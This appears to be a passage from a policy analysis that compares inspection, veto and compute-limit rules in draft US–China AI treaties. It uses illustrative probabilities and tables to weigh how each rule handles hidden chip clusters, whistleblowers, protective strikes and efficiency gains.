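Once an inspection has approval, the draft is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty it is modeled on. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the host keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, while the draft allows 24 hours from the council's decision. The annex also exempts people leaving the site, and their private cars, from searches. The draft lets officials search both, which makes sense because a trained model can fit on a drive in someone's pocket.

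Drafters would also need new rules on managed access. The annex allows the host to cover computers and log them off. This barely hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, but in a data centre it could hide what they came to see. A host that limits access must still try to resolve the concern in some other way. There, it could keep the screens off and let the inspectors count chips and read the power meters.

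### The same case under three other rules

Under *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the accuser would need a majority of the ISIA's fifteen-member council, on which both powers would have seats. Suppose the accuser votes yes, the suspect votes no, and the other thirteen members each vote yes independently with the illustrative probabilities used earlier (0.7 for a justified inspection, 0.3 for an unjustified one). The council would then approve 94% of justified inspections and 6% of unjustified ones. If five of the thirteen were allies of the suspect who always voted no, it would approve 26% of justified inspections.

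The ISIA draft doesn't set a specific deadline for this vote either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows 24 hours for seeking consensus. If that period applies to inspections, the inspectors could enter within two days.

If a council of fifteen copied the red-light rule for chemical weapons, stopping an inspection would take twelve votes from the thirteen members not involved in the dispute, so any two of them could let it proceed by withholding their votes. Nearly every justified inspection would go ahead, but so would 94% of unjustified ones.

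The last option is a quota of inspections as of right, like the one in New START but also covering undeclared buildings. The accuser would name a building and inspect it without a vote. The quota could be the 20 visits a year that both drafts already set as a maximum.

| Rule | Time from request to access | Who can block it | Exposure to abusive requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition draft | 24 hours after consensus, with no deadline for reaching it | The suspect alone | Almost none |
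| ISIA draft | About two days | Eight of 15 members, by voting no or abstaining | Low, unless the accuser has many allies |
| Red-light rule, council of 15 | About a day and a half | Twelve of the 13 members not involved | High, up to 20 visits a year |
| Quota as of right | One day | Nobody | High, up to 20 visits a year |

The times for the last three rules assume that an accuser skips the request for an explanation. They also assume that the host has approved a list of inspectors in advance and can't block the visit by rejecting names.

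In a council of two, the red-light rule and the quota have the same effect, because the accuser would never vote to cancel its own request.

A quota works well only if the accuser has a short list of suspicious buildings. If one of 40 buildings hides a cluster and inspectors choose 20 at random, they have a 50% chance of finding it that year. With 200 buildings, the chance is 10%. The accuser could also use its visits to see weapons laboratories that interest it for other reasons, so the host would need managed access.

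In this comparison, the quota is the better rule for a US–China agreement, as long as both governments can accept up to 20 unwelcome visits a year. Neither has yet accepted anything similar for data centres. The drafts' deadlines are short compared with a training run of several weeks, so the suspect's veto is the bigger problem.

### What the accuser can do after a veto

The coalition draft lets the accuser keep investigating without a vote. The accuser can use its own satellites and spies, and the suspect must not deliberately hide anything from them. The accuser also receives everything the technical body collects, unfiltered, including advance notice of every planned chip transfer and a register of each state's chip clusters, which states update at least every 90 days.

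Checking the chip register for missing chips may be more useful than searching for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect chip tracking to be more reliable, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. But the register can't show where the missing chips went, and a run as long as DeepSeek-V3's could begin and end between two updates.

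Whistleblowers might know where the chips are. The draft offers them and their families asylum, bans retaliation and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work. Suppose 200 people know about the secret project, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 87% over a year, but only 28% over two months. A state that watches its scientists closely could make both chances much lower.

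None of these methods gets inspectors into the building. They may convince the accuser, and a defector, unlike an intercepted message, can speak in public. Other governments would still have to decide whether to believe a witness the accuser is sheltering.

The accuser also has vetoes. It could withhold approval from every medium-sized training run in the suspect's territory until its inspectors got in. It could also block sales of chip-making equipment to the suspect, which require consensus, and probably chip shipments too. Scher and colleagues don't present these powers as a remedy for a blocked inspection, but they would put real pressure on a suspect with a large AI industry. The suspect could retaliate in the same way, and hospitals and companies in both countries would lose models that have nothing to do with the dispute.

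### Would a blocked inspection make an attack more likely?

The accuser's last resort is a "protective action" such as sabotage or a military strike. This requires "credible evidence", but evidence of a large hidden run would be enough, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the accuser would have to try measures such as sanctions first.

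A blocked inspection is weak evidence of a hidden training run. Suppose 30 of every 100 suspicions are correct, guilty states always block inspections, and innocent states block half of them to protect other secrets. Then 65 inspections are blocked, 30 of them by guilty states, so a block raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 46%.

Now suppose no state can block an inspection and inspectors find nine in ten hidden clusters. They confirm 27 violations and find nothing in the other 73 cases, only three of which involve a hidden cluster. The effect on the number of attacks depends on how sure the accuser wants to be before it strikes.

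| The accuser attacks if it is at least | Suspect can block | Suspect cannot block |
|---|---|---|
| 40% sure | 65 attacks, 35 of them mistaken | Up to 27 attacks, none mistaken |
| 80% sure | No attacks | Up to 27 attacks, none mistaken |

Removing the veto prevents mistaken attacks by a nervous accuser, but it could lead a cautious accuser to attack more often, because inspectors would supply the proof it was waiting for. In either case, the actual number of attacks should be below 27, since a state caught with a hidden cluster might shut it down. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

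A government that signed this agreement would probably be quick to accuse others of violating it, since it would have to take seriously the possibility that superintelligence could kill everyone. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would want to be very sure before bombing the other. Sabotage by cyberattack seems likelier than an air strike. The draft asks other parties not to retaliate against a measured protective action, but a state that refused to admit inspectors would be unlikely to accept an attack without retaliating.

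Past cases don't settle the question. States have attacked both countries that obstructed inspectors and countries that admitted them, and none of the targets had a nuclear arsenal like China's or America's. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998 after it stopped cooperating with inspectors, a campaign that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for protective actions. But inspectors were working in Iraq until shortly before the 2003 invasion, and in Iran when Israel attacked in 2025. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the United States considered a strike the following year but negotiated instead.

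The ISIA draft also allows such strikes, though Article XII in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires the council to report on each one to a conference of all the parties. An accuser under those rules has a decent chance of getting an inspection first, so it would have a harder time claiming that it had no choice but to strike.

### A computing limit that one member can freeze

In the second case, which involves no accusation, the technical body proposes to cut the limit from 10^24 operations to about 1.1 × 10^23. This would keep the limit equally strict, because efficiency has tripled in each of the past two years. One of the two powers, whose companies train many models just under the existing limit, vetoes the change.

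Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, before the reasoning models that now lead the field. The study's margin of error ran from roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The table adds a slower rate of 1.3, in case the agreement's restrictions on research mostly work. It also includes the size of the largest cluster that can escape monitoring, which has to shrink at the same rate as the limit.

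| Yearly fall in computation needed | Equally strict limit after one year | After two years | Largest unmonitored cluster after two years (now 16 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 7.7 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 9 chips |
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5 chips |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | fewer than 2 chips |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^22 | less than 1 chip |

At the two faster rates, the body would soon have to monitor clusters of one or two chips. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt anyone could monitor them. This is their main reason for proposing to restrict the research behind the gains.

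*Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies restricts research into any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI development more efficient. The coalition draft restricts only research into methods for general-purpose AI that would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed or significantly raise capabilities. A 30% gain might not count as dramatic, but four such gains would multiply efficiency by 2.9, almost a year of progress at the threefold annual rate. The coalition could therefore need to lower its limit more often than the ISIA, although any one member can block the change.

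A short delay in changing the limit does much less harm than a short delay in inspecting hidden chips. At the threefold rate, waiting a month to change the limit weakens it by about 9%. If an inspection comes a month late, 10,000 hidden chips can do 13 times the permitted computation during that month. A council can therefore take several weeks over a new limit, provided that it eventually decides.

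Sudden advances are the exception. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. After another such advance, the director could lower the limit to 1.4 × 10^23 the same day. Thirty days later, one member could restore the old limit by withholding its consent, even though every developer now had the better method.

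An automatic yearly cut in the limit would avoid the veto but might be badly wrong. If the limit fell threefold a year while efficiency improved only 1.3-fold, it would be about five times too strict after two years, and one member could block the correction. Tying the limit to measured progress would be better. The coalition's technical body can already test models that developers train within the limits, so the two powers could agree when they sign on a formula for calculating each new limit from the test results. They would still argue about the tests, but a neutral expert could settle those disputes, as one does for dams on the Indus, as long as neither power could veto the expert's answer.

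The annotations in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggest another option, giving each technical definition its own procedure depending on how much it matters and how fast the technology changes. For example, one power's support could be enough to keep an emergency cut to a limit in force for a year, while any increase would need the support of both. Either power could then impose a year of tighter limits on the other, but would have to obey them too.
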